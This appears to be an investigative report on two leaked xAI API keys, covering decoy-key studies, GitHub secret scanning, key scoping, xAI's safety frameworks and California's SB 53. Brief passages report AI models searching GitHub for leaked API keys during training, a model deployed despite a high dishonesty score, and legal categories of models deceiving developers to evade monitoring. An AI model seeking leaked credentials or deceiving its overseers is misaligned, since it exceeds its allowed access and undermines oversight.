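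The tests disagree about GitLab, which is unsurprising given one decoy and a gap of more than a year between them. Both tests found GitHub to be the most dangerous place to leak a key. Truffle Security attributes this to GitHub's live feed of new commits, which lets a program collect them every few minutes. GitHub was already easy to monitor in 2019. Meli and colleagues planted strings there and found them through the site's ordinary search after a median of 20 seconds, according to *How bad can it git* (2019), a blog summary of their study.

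In June 2026, Codatus tested 75 private repositories, each with a working Amazon key (*Who's watching private repos turn public*, 2026). It made them public for periods between 60 seconds and 12 hours, with 15 repositories for each period, and then made them private again. The first use of a key came after six minutes, and most first visits came at around eight. No outsider reached the keys that were public for only a minute.

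Outsiders used the keys 139 times. One operation, working from two rented addresses, made 126 of those attempts and only checked with Amazon whether the key was live. Another eight came from a machine running TruffleHog, which made the same check. The other five, all from one machine, tried to list what the account contained. GitGuardian emailed Codatus about nine of the 75 repositories.

Most of the first users of leaked keys were programs building or checking lists of live keys, and some of those programs belong to security companies. When an instructor at the SANS Internet Storm Center, a volunteer group that tracks attacks, planted keys on GitHub, the alerts started within minutes and almost all of the attempts came from one company.

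Clutch Security saw more serious abuse of its decoys. Intruders logged in to its test accounts, explored them, and tried to gain wider permissions and run costly computing jobs. Clutch concluded that the activity was organised and deliberate. Clutch sells protection against such attacks, and Codatus ended its post with an advertisement for a $99-a-month monitoring service, but others can easily check the timings, which agree reasonably well.

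The first xAI leak lasted 59 days, more than 10,000 times as long as the eight minutes before a first visit. Elez's key was public for at most about a day, which is still about 180 times as long as those eight minutes. In Clutch's test, someone used the key within five days on every site where anyone used it at all.

The decoys were Amazon keys, though, and strangers may have been slower to try an xAI key. Thieves have known the format of Amazon keys for well over a decade, and they can use any Amazon account to run machines that earn money. Far fewer xAI keys were in circulation in March 2025, and a harvesting program would have needed a rule to recognise them. GitGuardian's scanner had such a rule, since it caught the key, but it is unknown how many thieves' programs did.

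### Stolen AI keys

Running models on someone else's key takes little skill. A writer for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, set up TruffleHog on a laptop, found keys in public repositories and used one to run models on Hugging Face, all in less than ten minutes.

Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys* warns that the owner of a leaked key may only find out from the bill. The group's scanner had found 103 different OpenAI keys on public web pages by September 2025. Truffle Security found that only 9.5% of the Amazon accounts whose budget settings it could read had any alert for unexpected spending. These were cloud accounts, but there is no obvious reason to think AI customers are more careful.

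Resellers also trade on stolen AI keys, according to Anthropic's September report, but there is little evidence of how large the trade is. None of the scans or decoy tests followed an AI key to a buyer or recorded a price.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that its models had searched GitHub for leaked API keys during training (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training*).

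The public models on the first xAI key may have been worth more to a reseller than the private ones, because few customers would have known to ask for research-grok-2p5v-1018. A reseller could have sold cheap access to the public Grok models without noticing or caring that the same key opened an unreleased one.

### The CISA contractor's cloud keys

A 2026 government case resembles the first xAI leak in several respects but was considerably worse. On May 18, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) revealed that a contractor for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) kept a public GitHub repository named "Private-CISA". CISA helps other parts of government and industry defend their computer systems.

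The repository held 844 megabytes. One file contained administrator keys to three accounts on AWS GovCloud, the part of Amazon's cloud reserved for government work. Another listed plain-text user names and passwords for dozens of internal systems. According to the commit logs, the contractor had switched off GitHub's default block on uploading secrets. Guillaume Valadon, a GitGuardian researcher, called it "the worst leak that I've witnessed in my career".

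The repository's owner did not answer GitGuardian's alerts, so on May 15 Valadon asked Brian Krebs for help reaching CISA. Philippe Caturegli, who had publicised the first xAI leak and told Krebs what the second key opened, tested the cloud keys to see whether they worked and what they gave access to. He suspected the contractor was using GitHub to move files between a work laptop and a home computer.

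The contractor created the repository on November 13, 2025, 183 days before Valadon contacted Krebs. That is about three times as long as the first xAI exposure, although some of the credentials may have gone up later.

CISA had the repository taken down soon after it heard of the problem, but Caturegli said that the Amazon keys kept working for another 48 hours. *CISA Contractor Left AWS Admin Credentials Exposed On Public GitHub* (Asokan, 2026) reported that CISA later said it had taken "swift and comprehensive action" within moments. Both accounts can be true if CISA dealt with the repository first and needed more time to revoke the keys, which its systems may have depended on. xAI had a simpler key to revoke and acted faster.

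In May the agency said it had no indication that sensitive data had been compromised, and in July it published an account of its response, from which KrebsOnSecurity (2026) drew lessons for other organisations. xAI has published nothing comparable about either key.

The CISA case makes long exposure weaker evidence that a company is especially careless. CISA, whose job is computer security, failed for about six months to notice its own administrator keys in a repository with its name on it. But the case is a poor excuse for xAI. CISA's contractor had deliberately turned off a safeguard, and CISA would have had to recognise keys issued by Amazon, while xAI would only have had to recognise keys it had issued itself.

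### Whether anyone used the xAI keys

Strangers probably check leaked keys much more often than they exploit them. This would explain why scans found thousands of Amazon keys still live after years, in accounts that cost their owners a few cents a month, even though strangers tried keys within minutes in decoy tests. A harvester who learns that a key opens an empty account has no reason to return. In Codatus's test, 134 of the 139 uses went no further than a check.

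Both kinds of research show that hiding a leaked key does little good. In Codatus's test, 38 of the 139 uses came after the repository was private again. Truffle Security's August 2026 study of leaked Amazon keys found that 43% had turned up more than once. Some were in public datasets for training AI models, and a key's owner has no practical way to remove it from those datasets.

These results make it more likely than not that somebody besides GitGuardian and Caturegli copied the first xAI key, which sat for two months on the site that harvesters watch most closely. The case for Elez's key is weaker because it was public for a day at most, though harvesters found most of the decoys on GitHub within a day. The main uncertainty in both cases is how many harvesters were looking for xAI keys at the time.

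Someone who copies a key may never use it to question tweet-rejector about its training data. The scans measure how many keys are exposed and how many still work, but they don't show whether anyone has used them. The decoy tests do record use, but only of Amazon keys in accounts set up for the purpose.

The harmless request used to check an Amazon key returns the identity of the account. A harvester who checked an xAI key by requesting its list of models would have learned more, because the list included dozens of private models, some of which xAI had not announced. None of these researchers planted an xAI key, so there isn't even a rough rate for estimating how often harvesters read such a list or go on to query the models.

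## The key controls xAI and GitHub had in place, and what each would have stopped

Strangers tried decoy keys posted on GitHub within minutes, so a safeguard that relies on someone reading an email will usually be too slow. GitHub has two faster safeguards, push protection and partner alerts. Neither covered xAI's keys when the first key leaked in March 2025. Probably neither covered them on July 13, when Marko Elez published the second key, though the evidence for that date is less clear.

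### When GitHub began to recognise xAI keys

On May 19, 2025, GitHub's *Secret Protection expands default pattern support (May 2025)* listed xAI's key format among the formats added to secret scanning over the past month, so GitHub started looking for xAI keys no earlier than about April 19. The first key had been public since March 2. GitHub therefore couldn't have recognised it for at least the first 48 days, and perhaps never did before the repository disappeared around May 1.

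That list has columns for partner alerts, user alerts and push protection, and xAI had only one tick. The tick was almost certainly for user alerts, which appear in the repository's security tab and reach only the people who run the repository. Heroku and Salesforce, two software companies, also had one tick for some of their keys, and GitHub's *About secret scanning patterns* still did not list them as partners for those keys in April 2026. Groq, a chip company unrelated to Grok, had two ticks in May and was a partner by April 2026.

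The validity checks that GitHub added on July 22 run only in repositories whose owners have turned them on. They label an alert but don't disable the key, so they don't help an owner who never looks at the alerts.

Push protection is harder to date. On August 5, GitHub's *Secret Protection expands default pattern support and adds additional validators* (2025) reported that xAI keys now had it. GitHub said it had added the new formats in that announcement over the past two months, but xAI's format was not new and appeared in a separate, undated list of updates. If the same two months apply, push protection for xAI keys began between about June 5 and August 5, a period that includes July 13.

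The leak itself is better evidence of whether the block was live on July 13. Push protection is on by default for public repositories, so if it had covered xAI keys that day, GitHub would have stopped Elez's upload unless he overrode the warning or had switched the feature off. Krebs described the leak as inadvertent, so the block probably wasn't live yet, but nobody has asked Elez whether he saw a warning.

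### Partner alerts and the date xAI joined

GitHub has run its partner programme since 2018. When OpenAI joined in June 2021, GitHub said OpenAI would automatically disable leaked keys and notify their owners within a few seconds. When Anthropic joined in August 2024, GitHub said Anthropic would likewise revoke leaked keys and notify users.

xAI now tells its customers much the same thing. In its security FAQ, SpaceXSI describes itself as a partner in GitHub's programme that disables leaked keys and emails their owners. The statement was already there on May 9, 2026, but the arrangement is older than that. GitHub's *secret scanning パターンについて*, the Japanese version of its table of formats, marked xAI as a partner by October 2025.

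GitHub's changelogs don't give the date on which xAI joined. The August list mentions only push protection for xAI, but the list is incomplete, since it omits the validity checks GitHub had announced in July. On this evidence, xAI joined between late May and October.

The first key kept working for 59 days, and Elez's still worked the day after he committed it, which suggests that xAI was not receiving partner alerts. If it had been receiving them and acting on them as OpenAI did, both keys would have stopped working almost at once. But xAI gives no time for its response and doesn't describe it as automatic, so it could have received an alert about Elez's key in July and been slow to act.

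| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | OpenAI becomes a GitHub partner |
| August 2024 | Anthropic becomes a GitHub partner |
| November 4, 2024 | xAI opens its API to the public in beta |
| February 7, 2025 | xAI lets team administrators view audit logs |
| March 2, 2025 | GitGuardian finds the first leaked key |
| April 19 to May 19, 2025 | GitHub starts detecting xAI keys at some point in this month |
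| About May 1, 2025 | The first key stops working |
| June 6, 2025 | xAI releases its Management API |
| July 13, 2025 | Elez commits the second key |
| July 22, 2025 | GitHub announces validity checks for xAI keys |
| August 5, 2025 | GitHub reports that push protection covers xAI keys |
| By October 2025 | GitHub lists xAI as a partner |

xAI's short time in the API business partly excuses it. Going by the API dates in its release notes, it had been selling access for only four months when the first key leaked, and it became a GitHub partner within a year of opening the API. Some other AI companies were slower. In April 2026 GitHub still listed no partner alerts for Google's Gemini keys or for Mistral's and Perplexity's keys, while xAI's keys had all four of the main protections that OpenAI's had.

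But the programme was open to AI companies long before xAI had an API, and xAI didn't need GitHub's help to find its own keys. The keys begin with "xai-", the string that GitGuardian's detector looks for. With a similar scanner, xAI could have found the first key as GitGuardian did, and then disabled it.

### What xAI's API let the owner of a key control

xAI has published guidance on key settings for customers but nothing on how it configures staff keys. Staff and customer keys probably run on the same system. KrebsOnSecurity reported that GitGuardian told xAI the first leaked key worked on the company's ordinary API under the employee's identity. If so, the employee could have used the same settings as a customer, but it is unknown whether xAI asked staff to use them.

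Permission scope is the oldest of these settings. xAI's *Create API Key*, a page from the time of Grok-1, told users that a new key started with no permissions and advised them to select only the ones they needed. The options then were chatting with Grok and querying the raw Grok-1 model.

xAI's current guide to the Management API, which lets customers create and delete keys from a program, gives a less secure example. It creates a key that has access to every model and every type of request, has no expiry date, and allows 100 requests a minute. A programmer who copied it would have a key much like the two that leaked. The rate limit would have done little to stop a thief, who could still have made about 8.5 million requests over 59 days.

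xAI's documentation of the optional expiry date is from 2026, and it isn't clear that staff or customers could set one in early 2025.

Ordinary xAI keys can't be restricted to particular network addresses, according to GitGuardian's reference page. xAI seems to have built a similar restriction for management keys, because the information it returns about them includes a field for address ranges. OpenAI offers an *IP allowlist* for ordinary requests. When it is switched on, the server refuses requests from any address not on the list, even if the key is valid.

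xAI introduced audit logs three weeks before the first leak, but they may not have helped much in detecting misuse of a leaked key. xAI's FAQ describes them as a list of all user interactions with its API server, while the Management API guide describes a record of changes to keys, settings and team membership. The guide is probably more accurate, since the FAQ elsewhere gives key creation and team changes as examples. If so, the audit log would not have recorded a stranger's questions to tweet-rejector.

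Any requests made with the leaked key would have appeared in xAI's stored requests. By default, the company keeps the full text of requests and answers for 30 days to investigate suspected abuse, then deletes it. If that rule covered staff keys in 2025, then on May 1 xAI could have read what anyone had asked since about April 1. The text of any requests from March would have been deleted, and the security logs, which are kept longer, might show only that somebody had sent them. Elez's key was easier to investigate, because xAI had a month from the commit before any request text was deleted.

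### Working the two leaks through the controls

The easiest place to stop either leak was the programmer's own computer. A .gitignore entry would have helped only with the first key, but a scanner that checks each commit for strings beginning "xai-" would have caught both. A commenter on Krebs's May story said his company asks its developers to run a similar tool before they push. However, each programmer has to install the scanner and can skip the check. xAI could have put the scanner on staff laptops, but it probably had no control over the computer Elez was using.

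Push protection is stronger because it runs on GitHub's servers and doesn't depend on the programmer's setup. It would have blocked both uploads, since it looks for the key in any kind of file. A user can override it, as the CISA contractor did by switching it off, but neither xAI leaker appears to have wanted the key online. GitHub can also add the block for companies that aren't partners, as it did for Perplexity's keys. GitHub is therefore at least as responsible as xAI for the lack of push protection in March.

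Once a key was public, the outcome depended on who was alerted. GitHub's user alerts would have gone to the repository's owner, who in the first case had apparently done nothing about GitGuardian's email. Elez may well have received one in July, since GitHub was detecting xAI keys by then, but he would have learned nothing from it that Caturegli didn't tell him. Partner alerts avoid relying on the owner because they go to the company that issued the key, which can disable it. With partner alerts working at the speed GitHub described for OpenAI, xAI would have disabled the first key in less than the eight minutes or so that harvesters took to reach the decoys.

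A published security contact, which xAI has since added, would have helped much less. It would have saved GitGuardian a few hours in the first leak. In the second, nobody is known to have written to xAI before the story came out.

The rules in xAI's security.txt file could also discourage a report like GitGuardian's. They exclude unvalidated findings from automated tools and "highly speculative reports about theoretical damage". GitGuardian had checked that the key worked, so the first exclusion wouldn't apply, but the second might because GitGuardian could only speculate about what someone could learn from the private models.

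xAI could easily revoke the key in both cases. A team administrator can list every key in the team, with its creator and expiry date, and delete any of them, so xAI didn't need Elez's cooperation. Administrators can also filter the list by permission. If that filter existed when the Management API came out in June 2025, xAI had five weeks in which one request could have listed every key in a given team with an asterisk in its permissions. Anyone reading the list might have noticed a key belonging to Elez, who by then worked for the government.

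If every other control failed, only limits on which models a key could open and where it could be used would have helped. A key restricted to one development model would have exposed one private model instead of dozens. Restricting both keys to approved IP addresses would have made them useless to strangers from the moment they leaked, though it might also have locked out Elez unless xAI had approved his network.

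The last two columns of this table show what each control would have done if xAI, GitHub or the key's owner had been using it.

| Control | Available in March? | Available on July 13? | First leak | Second leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner on the programmer's computer | Yes | Yes | Prevented | Prevented |
| .env file listed in .gitignore | Yes | Yes | Prevented | No effect |
| GitHub push protection | No | Probably not | Prevented, unless overridden | Prevented, unless overridden |
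| GitHub alert to the repository's owner | No | Yes | Little effect | Little effect |
| Partner alert and automatic disabling | No | Probably not | Cut from 59 days to seconds | Cut from at least a day to seconds |
| Clear security contact | No | Probably | A few hours shorter | No known effect |
| Key limited to named models | Probably | Probably | Narrowed from at least 60 models to a few | Narrowed from at least 52 models to a few |
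| Seven-day expiry | Unknown | Unknown | Cut to seven days at most | No effect, unless the key was already old |
| Address limit | Not known to exist | Not known to exist | Key useless to strangers | Key useless to strangers |
| Disabling keys when staff leave | Yes | Yes | No effect | Prevented, if the key came from an old job |

### What tighter keys cost researchers

Expiry dates help only if keys are short-lived. If a key leaks at a random point in its lifetime, it has half that lifetime left on average. A seven-day key would have about three and a half days left, and a 90-day key about 45. The 90-day key would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of remaining valid for all 59 days of the first leak. Programmers often commit a key soon after creating it, so the time left would tend to be longer than these averages.

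If the key had expired after an hour, a harvester who found it after eight minutes could have used it for at most 52 minutes. At the 60 requests a minute assumed earlier for the first leak, that is about 3,100 requests instead of 5.1 million. But one-hour keys are awkward for research, because an overnight test of 40 versions of a model would stop after the first few unless the script could get a new key.

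To do that, the script needs another credential. In xAI's system the obvious candidate is a management key, which can create new keys and would be worse to leak than the ordinary key it replaces. A better design is for the researcher to sign in with a company account each morning and for a tool on the laptop to fetch new keys during the day. Somebody has to build and maintain that tool, and xAI warns of a slight delay before a new key works on all its servers, so the delay would recur with every renewal.

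Narrow scopes cause a different problem. A researcher comparing a new version of Grok with the previous ten has to list all eleven in the key's permissions and edit the key whenever a colleague produces another. If each edit needs approval, people will ask for an asterisk, which grants access to every model, or borrow a key from someone who has one. Borrowing is particularly bad for security because xAI's records would then show the wrong person's name. xAI tells customers not to share keys because doing so risks unauthorised access.

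IP address limits are a nuisance for people who work from home or travel. OpenAI recommends its allowlist for production systems whose requests come from fixed addresses. Researchers without a fixed address could route their traffic through the company's network, which is common and adds little work beyond an extra login.

xAI could have avoided most of this cost by treating the models differently. An asterisk is limited to the key's own team, so xAI could have left its researchers with broad access to ordinary development versions and moved anything built for SpaceX or Tesla to a separate team with its own short-lived keys. Few people working on Grok would have needed grok-spacex-2024-11-04 on a normal day.

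## What xAI has published about staff access to its models

The main public evidence of xAI's internal rules is its safety framework, which explains how it will manage severe risks from its models. xAI has published a draft and three later versions. None of them mentions the leaked keys, a two-person rule, limits on staff API keys or logs of which models staff query. If xAI had moved its SpaceX and Tesla models to a separate team with more restricted keys after the leaks, outsiders would have had no way of knowing.

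### The framework before and after the leaks

xAI (2025) dated the first draft of its *Risk Management Framework* February 10, 2025, and xAI issued another draft ten days later. The February 20 draft has one sentence on information security, in which xAI said it intended to adopt standards good enough to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing Grok. That phrase covers criminals, rival companies and lone hackers, but not governments. The draft applied only to future models that xAI had not yet begun to develop, so it did not cover the models that the first key was about to expose. GitGuardian found that key on March 2.

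xAI had promised an updated version within three months, but took six. When xAI (2025) published it on August 20, about five weeks after Marko Elez's leak, the intention had become an accomplished fact. xAI now claimed to have security standards "sufficient to prevent its critical model information from being stolen" by the same kind of attacker. It did not define critical model information or describe any of the standards.

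The timing makes this claim hard to accept. xAI said in its lawsuit against Xuechen Li, one of its engineers, that a log review on August 11 showed he had copied confidential files to a personal system. xAI published its assurance on August 20 and sued him on August 28. An engineer leaving for a competitor is clearly a motivated non-state actor. Either xAI did not count the files as critical model information, although it told the court they could save a competitor billions of dollars, or the assurance was wrong when xAI published it.

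Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, called the claim not credible in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025). He pointed out that xAI had offered no justification, outside audit or summary of test results, and that even Google did not claim to be so secure. His best argument is that a criminal group can bribe, threaten or trick an employee, so a company that is very exposed to its own staff is also exposed to many outsiders. He also cited the Grok conversations that search engines had indexed, which is weaker evidence because a company could design a share button badly and still guard its models well.

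The August version also introduced measures against large-scale extraction and distillation of reasoning traces, the text a model produces while working through a problem. This is the only part of the framework's security section that covers the use of a model as well as the theft of its weights. If xAI applied the measures to staff accounts, they might have detected someone running a leaked key day and night for two months, but probably not a stranger who asked a few hundred questions about SpaceX.

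On December 30, 2025, xAI (2025) renamed the document the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* and listed specific practices for the first time: encryption of model weights, real-time monitoring to prevent unauthorised transfer, and role-based access controls, which attach permissions to a job rather than to a person. The framework still addressed attacks by non-state actors, and xAI repeated its claim that its security was sufficient.

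xAI (2026) went further in the version that took effect on June 30, 2026. It promised to maintain a written "Security Goal" covering insider threats and state-sponsored actors as well as sophisticated non-state ones, and to review it every year. It also said that it manages access through regular reviews and least privilege, the principle that people get only the access their work requires. This was 16 months after the first leak and almost a year after the second. The claim that its security was sufficient had gone.

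| Version | Attackers named | What xAI said it protects | Staff access |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 20, 2025 (draft) | Motivated non-state actors | Grok, from theft | Nothing |
| August 20, 2025 | Motivated non-state actors | "Critical model information" and reasoning traces | Nothing |
| December 30, 2025 | Motivated non-state actors | The same, with encryption of weights | Role-based controls |
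| June 30, 2026 | Sophisticated non-state actors, insiders, state-sponsored actors | Weights, reasoning traces, personal data and user content | Role-based controls, least privilege, regular reviews |

Even the June wording might not rule out a key like those that leaked. Its sentence on least privilege is in a paragraph about protecting personal data and users' content, so it may not apply to staff querying private models. Role-based control would allow a researcher's key to open 60 models if xAI's rule let every researcher query every internal model. Monitoring for unauthorised transfer would not catch someone querying a model with a valid key, because querying transfers no weights.

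### Safeguards on unreleased models

The frameworks are mostly about stopping customers from using Grok for harm, such as making biological weapons. xAI trains its models to refuse, gives them instructions in the system prompt, and uses filters to screen conversations. In the 2025 and 2026 versions, it describes its most basic safeguard as training and instructing its *publicly deployed* models to decline harmful requests. It also says it may reserve a model's full abilities for trusted parties.

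A leaked key could expose a model without all its safeguards, because some of them sit outside the model. According to xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the company deployed that coding model with a fixed passage at the start of its system prompt reminding it of the safety policy. A development version on a staff key might have had no such passage and no filters, since researchers often need to see how a model behaves without them. Nobody has reported whether the leaked models had either. If they didn't, a stranger with the key would have had access that xAI's policy meant to reserve for people it had vetted.

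xAI has said something about internal use of its models, but mostly about a different danger. In the February 2025 draft it intended to build in adequate safeguards before "broad internal or external deployment". In December it said that it reviews catastrophic risks "like oversight evasion" before extensive internal rollout. Oversight evasion means that a model itself avoids human control. A review of that kind asks whether a new Grok is safe to let loose on the company's work, and could pass a model without anyone asking which employees should have access to it.

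### Why the wording changed

New laws explain the tougher wording better than the leaks do. xAI published the December version two days before California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect, and says there that it complies with the act. The law requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer". The practices xAI added that month include encrypting weights and monitoring for unauthorised transfer.

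The June 2026 version likewise follows the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its footnotes cite the code's safety and security chapter, which also uses the term "Security Goal" and calls for developers to consider insiders. The leaks or the Li case may also have influenced the additions, but xAI gives neither as a reason, and a company that had never leaked a key would have had to make much the same ones.

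### How far outsiders can check xAI's security claims

In its June framework, xAI says it based its standards on NIST 800-171, a US government standard for protecting sensitive but unclassified government information on contractors' systems. That standard includes least privilege and logging. This is a weaker claim than saying that xAI meets every requirement, and NIST designed the standard for government documents, not for models that hundreds of engineers need to query.

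xAI also cites a SOC 2 Type II evaluation, and SpaceXSI tells API customers that it is compliant. SOC 2 is a type of report in which an independent accountant examines a company's controls against criteria for security and, if the company chooses, for availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. In a Type 2 report the accountant also tests, usually on samples, whether the controls worked over a period of months.

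Whether xAI's audit covered staff access to its models depends on which systems the accountant examined, and xAI has not published the systems or dates covered. By comparison, METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), from a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, covers one named software platform as of August 1, 2025. OpenAI states that its 2025 report covers January to June of that year and applies to its API and its business and education versions of ChatGPT. If xAI's audit covers only the systems that serve customers, it may not cover how research teams share unreleased models. But the first leaked key worked on xAI's ordinary API, so an audit of that API might well include staff accounts.

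Customers who sign a non-disclosure agreement can get more details. A SOC 2 report normally has to describe significant incidents that resulted from failed controls, so if xAI's audit covered the spring of 2025, these customers might learn more about the leaks than the public has, but they couldn't publish it. A SOC 2 report can also list exceptions and still reach a favourable conclusion, so "compliant" doesn't mean that the auditor found none.

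The Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI* shows that xAI has had a security questionnaire on file for Grok since January 2026. The company fills in the form itself, answering yes, no or not applicable, with room to explain. A company could truthfully answer yes to a question about restricting access whether ten people or a thousand can query an unreleased model.

SpaceXSI says on its security page that it follows least privilege and need-to-know, assigns access through predefined security groups, keeps records of access to data for a year, and trains employees in security and privacy at least annually. These are the most direct public statements about staff access, but they appear under headings about data, and the page doesn't make clear whether that includes unreleased Grok models.

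SpaceX was more candid with investors, who can sue over misleading statements. In June 2026, the same month as xAI's latest framework, it filed an amended prospectus for its share offering. The risk section of this *S-1/A* lists insiders, credential harvesting and human error among the ways confidential information could get out, and includes source code and model weights in the property at risk. SpaceX warned that it could give no assurance that its security processes would work. Lawyers write such passages to cover everything that might go wrong, and this one mentions no particular incident, so it isn't an admission about the keys. But the warning is in tension with xAI's claim, published six months earlier, that its security was sufficient.

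### The broken honesty limit

The 2025 framework contained one commitment precise enough for an outsider to test. xAI said it would deploy a model only if its dishonesty rate was below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to the same question asked neutrally and under pressure to lie. Six days later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which it had measured at 71.9%.

The Information reported the breach in the week that California's governor signed SB 53, and credited Stein-Perlman with pointing it out. He told the publication that xAI was violating its policy and "trying to do so quietly". xAI had argued in the model card that the result did not raise serious concerns because people would use the model for coding, not as a general assistant, and because its dangerous abilities were weaker than Grok 4's. The framework contained no exception for such cases.

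xAI missed a numerical limit within a week and did not acknowledge it. Outsiders could notice only because xAI had published the figure that showed the miss. xAI has published no figures on staff access, such as the number of employees who can query unreleased models or the maximum lifetime of a staff key. If it broke its rules on role-based access, outsiders would probably learn about it only from another leak.

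### Whether SB 53 would require a report

California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts heavier duties on those whose annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million. xAI accepts that the law applies to it. The text is in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from internal and external parties and how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets. It must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent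 danger of death or serious injury.

The law did not exist when the keys leaked, but it is easy to test them against its four kinds of critical safety incident.

| What the law counts as an incident | Would the xAI leaks qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, changes to or removal of a frontier model's weights, causing death or bodily injury | No. The keys are not known to have opened weights, and nobody is known to have been hurt |
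| Harm from a catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, through a model's role in certain weapons or crimes or its escape from control | No |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | No |
| A model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | No |

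Even a much worse leak would not, by itself, have been reportable under the first definition. If a thief had copied the full weights of an unreleased Grok and sold them to a competitor, xAI would have had to tell California only if somebody was killed or injured as a result. Companies' security frameworks are mainly meant to prevent this kind of theft.

There is a reasonable case for a high threshold. Demir and colleagues found more than a thousand working keys on public websites in one scan, and a state emergency office that received a report about every leaked credential would soon stop reading them. The legislature was aiming at disasters, but it could still have covered theft of weights, which is rare and serious, without covering API keys.

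The law could also apply to leaks like these through its rules on developers' published frameworks. A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. The law also bars materially false or misleading statements about that compliance, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. xAI has now published a commitment to least privilege. If another staff key with access to 60 models appeared on GitHub, the attorney general could ask whether the holder's job required all of them. xAI could reply that the commitment concerns personal data, and the wording leaves some room for that reading.

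The public would probably learn little even about a reported incident. Reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the emergency office will publish only anonymised, combined information in annual reports starting in 2027. Any member of the public may submit a report, so GitGuardian could in principle have sent one, but the office would be looking for the same four kinds of incident.

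The act also protects employees who report dangers or violations, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The definition of these incidents is slightly wider here, because it includes unauthorised access to weights that causes property damage. The protection probably covers a member of the team that secures Grok's weights, but it may not cover an engineer who notices that everyone's API key gives access to every internal model. California's general whistleblower law could still apply to that engineer.

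### What other developers publish

Security researchers usually compare AI companies on a scale from RAND, a US research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a developer could probably stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professional hackers working alone or opportunistically. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies, and level 5 should stop their top-priority operations. xAI's "motivated non-state actor" falls around levels 2 and 3, depending on how capable the attacker is. xAI worked with RAND on its rules for biological and chemical weapons, but it does not place its own security on RAND's scale.

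The scale measures protection of model weights, which is also the main focus of the companies' own policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares 12 of these policies including xAI's, treats weight security as a standard component. xAI has not said publicly which employees may query an unreleased model, and few other developers say much about this either.

xAI's competitors have been more specific about access to model weights. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it requires two people to authorise access. OpenAI described an approval system for its research computers in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024). The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* ties its recommended protections to RAND's security levels.

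| Company | Published position on staff access |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025) | Two people must authorise access to weights; limits on how much data can leave the systems that hold them |
| OpenAI (2024) | Several people must approve access to sensitive weights; sensitive permissions expire |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Recommended RAND level rises with a model's dangerous abilities; no specific approval rule for staff |
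| xAI (2026) | Role-based controls, least privilege and regular reviews; no approval rule |

These documents are one to two years old, and the companies may have changed their practices since. Staff can also break the policies that the documents describe. Anthropic's 2025 policy explicitly did not require its protections to stop sophisticated insiders, so two-person approval there was not a claim of safety against determined employees. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI each committed to a rule that a whistleblower or auditor could check. xAI's nearest equivalent, a promise of regular reviews, doesn't specify how often they happen or what gets reviewed.

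### The case for saying little

A company can have good controls without writing about them, and xAI has had two that a reader of its framework would have had no reason to suspect. It logged data leaving staff laptops, which the public learned when the company described its safeguards in the suit against Li. The August 2025 framework does not mention any such software. xAI also had a code review for changes to Grok's prompts, which became widely known only when someone bypassed it in May 2025.

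Those examples show that a control may exist even if xAI hasn't published it. xAI may require short-lived staff keys today without having told anyone. But the examples offer little reassurance that its controls are strong. The laptop software recorded the alleged copying without blocking it, and one person evaded the prompt review.

Secrecy also makes attacks harder. An attacker who learns which two teams approve access to weights knows whose email to target, and a list of monitoring tools helps a thief avoid them. SB 53 therefore lets developers redact material to protect their cybersecurity, provided they describe what kind of information they removed and why.

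Security is a better reason for withholding some details than others. An attacker who learns that a company has a two-person rule learns little more than the need to fool two people. The brand names of security products are more useful to an intruder, yet SpaceXSI lists two of them, Cloudflare and Wiz, on its public security page. xAI has hardly any security reason to stay quiet about the 2025 leaks. It disabled the first key long ago, and presumably the second, and it could say whether strangers had used them without revealing how it detects such use. CISA, whose contractor exposed far more dangerous credentials, published an account of its response within about two months.
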